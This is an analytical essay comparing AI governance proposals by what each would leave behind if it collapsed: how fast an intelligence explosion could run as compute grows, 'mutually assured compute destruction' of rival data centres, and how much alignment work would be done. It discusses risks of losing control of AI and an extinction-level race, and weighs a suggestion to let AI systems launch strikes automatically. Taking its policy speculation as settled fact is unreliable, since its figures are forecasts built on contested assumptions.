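Forethought uses the planners' own numbers to calculate how much faster an intelligence explosion would be as compute grows. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast by 2033 (5²) and about 600 times as fast by 2040 (5⁴). In general, multiplying compute by *K* multiplies the speed by about *K*^0.7.

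In the discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, one reader objected that some steps take the same time however many chips there are. More compute can't make a week-long experiment give its result on the second day. This is a strong objection. Suppose the explosion would have taken a year without a deal, and a tenth of that year is waiting that compute can't shorten. Even if the other nine tenths shrank almost to nothing, the waiting would still take more than five weeks. Gan also makes a milder assumption about research than Forethought does, namely that doubling its speed takes four times as much compute.

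| How long an intelligence explosion would take if it would have taken a year without a deal | Deal fails in 2033 | Deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's figures | 2 weeks | Less than a day |
| Gan's assumption about compute and research | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| Forethought's figures, if a tenth of the year can't be shortened | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |

A single day therefore looks too extreme, but even seven weeks would leave governments very little time to act. The deal could also collapse if a rival could reach superintelligence within weeks of restarting, because a government that suspected the rival of planning to restart would be tempted to do so first.

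Like chips, the research that companies published under Plan A could fuel an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. It would include methods that regulators had judged too dangerous to use, and a government that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once. Each year, more companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an explosion of their own.

How much this matters depends partly on how dangerous the race already was. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. A failed deal looks worst to someone who thinks that a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and that ordinary AI development carries perhaps a 10 per cent risk of extinction. That person might reasonably prefer no deal to one that let chips pile up and then failed.

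### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project addresses this problem in Plan A with a mechanism called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from the rival power. If the deal broke down, each side could stop sending the messages and seize or destroy the other's new data centres. Kokotajlo expects that the operators would destroy their own chips to prevent their capture. Because the data centres would be far from either country's cities, he thinks seizing or destroying them would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on either country's own territory. Each country would be left with roughly the chips it had before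 the deal, so the race would resume at about its old speed.

Forethought has three doubts about enforcing a deal by destroying the data centres of a government that breaks it. Detecting the breach might take days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be well under way. Destroying the data centres might also take days, during which the government could copy its models elsewhere or send troops to defend the sites. The most serious doubt is whether the other side would choose to destroy them at all.

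The fear of retaliation that deters attacks in a nuclear stand-off would also protect a country that broke this deal. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could leave them alone and join the race. Destruction would also put China further behind. By Forethought's figures, the United States would own 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 per cent. After mutual destruction, the United States would hold 80 per cent of what survived and China 8 per cent, so China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. Stopping either side from quickly rebuilding would also require destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

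Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that wiping out a rival's data centres is supposed to be enormously costly, because no government should do it over a tariff. A government would do it only to prevent something even worse, such as losing all its power to a rival's superintelligence. But he accepted that the threat might fail in less extreme cases. A new American president might favour AI, and companies might have made enough progress on alignment to say they could now build superintelligence safely. Other governments might doubt this but still be unwilling to wreck their economies to stop the attempt. He thinks even that outcome would be better than today's race, since the world would have had several more years to prepare.

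*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missile launches. No instrument can detect the start of an intelligence explosion, so leaders would depend on experts who often disagree. Leaders might also use the threat for other purposes, since a country that relied less on AI than its rival could gain by destroying both sides' chips. The critic objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. One of the planners replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than none, and invited better proposals.

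Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a breach. This would make the threat more believable, but it would let AI carry out an act of war under an agreement that exists because people don't yet trust AI. The version of Plan A that limits chips instead of methods is more attractive. If that deal failed, companies would have no huge stock of new chips to switch on, and building them would take time. Governments could also change their minds more easily, because adding data centres later is much simpler than persuading owners to destroy existing ones.

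Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative but preferred chips for several reasons. He argued that nobody can uninvent a method, that new methods are more likely than extra chips to break the techniques that keep AI under control, and that spare compute would let companies use safer designs that run ten times less efficiently. Much depends on whether governments would destroy their data centres, and on present evidence Forethought's doubts seem stronger than the planners' answer.

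### What a failed ban leaves behind

A strict ban would leave less to fuel rapid AI development after it ended, but the amount depends on the ban's design. Scher and colleagues would let chip factories keep running, so the world could have many more chips when their ban failed than when it began. If the ban on research had held, methods for using those chips would have improved less than under Plan A. The comparison below is inferred from the proposals, since nobody has tried any of them.

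| If it collapsed after ten years | Chips | Methods | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft ban | More than at the start | Slightly better | Mostly human work on old models |
| A ban that dismantled the chip industry | Very few | Slightly better | Mostly human work with little computing power |
| A joint project | Many, mostly in the host countries | Much better, and known to the project's staff | Years of work on advanced models, perhaps still secret |
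| Plan A | Thousands of times more than at the start, unless the rivals destroyed them | Better, and public | Years of work by expert-level AI, mostly public |

A joint project would have one advantage over Plan A if it ended, because only a few sites could start an intelligence explosion, whereas Plan A would leave dozens of companies able to try. But the government that hosted the project would be best placed to restart it alone, and the other members might be left with only their returning scientists.

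Bans leave the world in the worst position if they fail. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working without advanced AI could solve alignment even in a decade. If he is right, the race would resume after a failed ten-year ban with alignment still unsolved. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people could solve it in a few years, so a permitted programme that failed after the same ten years might already have a solution, or most of one.

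It is less certain that anyone could use that knowledge. Kokotajlo expects that developers will need to pause several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess what they have built and perhaps redo some training. He thinks it absurd to expect all this to be done in three months. If a permitted programme collapsed with its data centres intact, the race might be over in less than three months. If a ban that had dismantled the chip industry ended, developers would know less about alignment, but they would have years to learn more while the factories were rebuilt.
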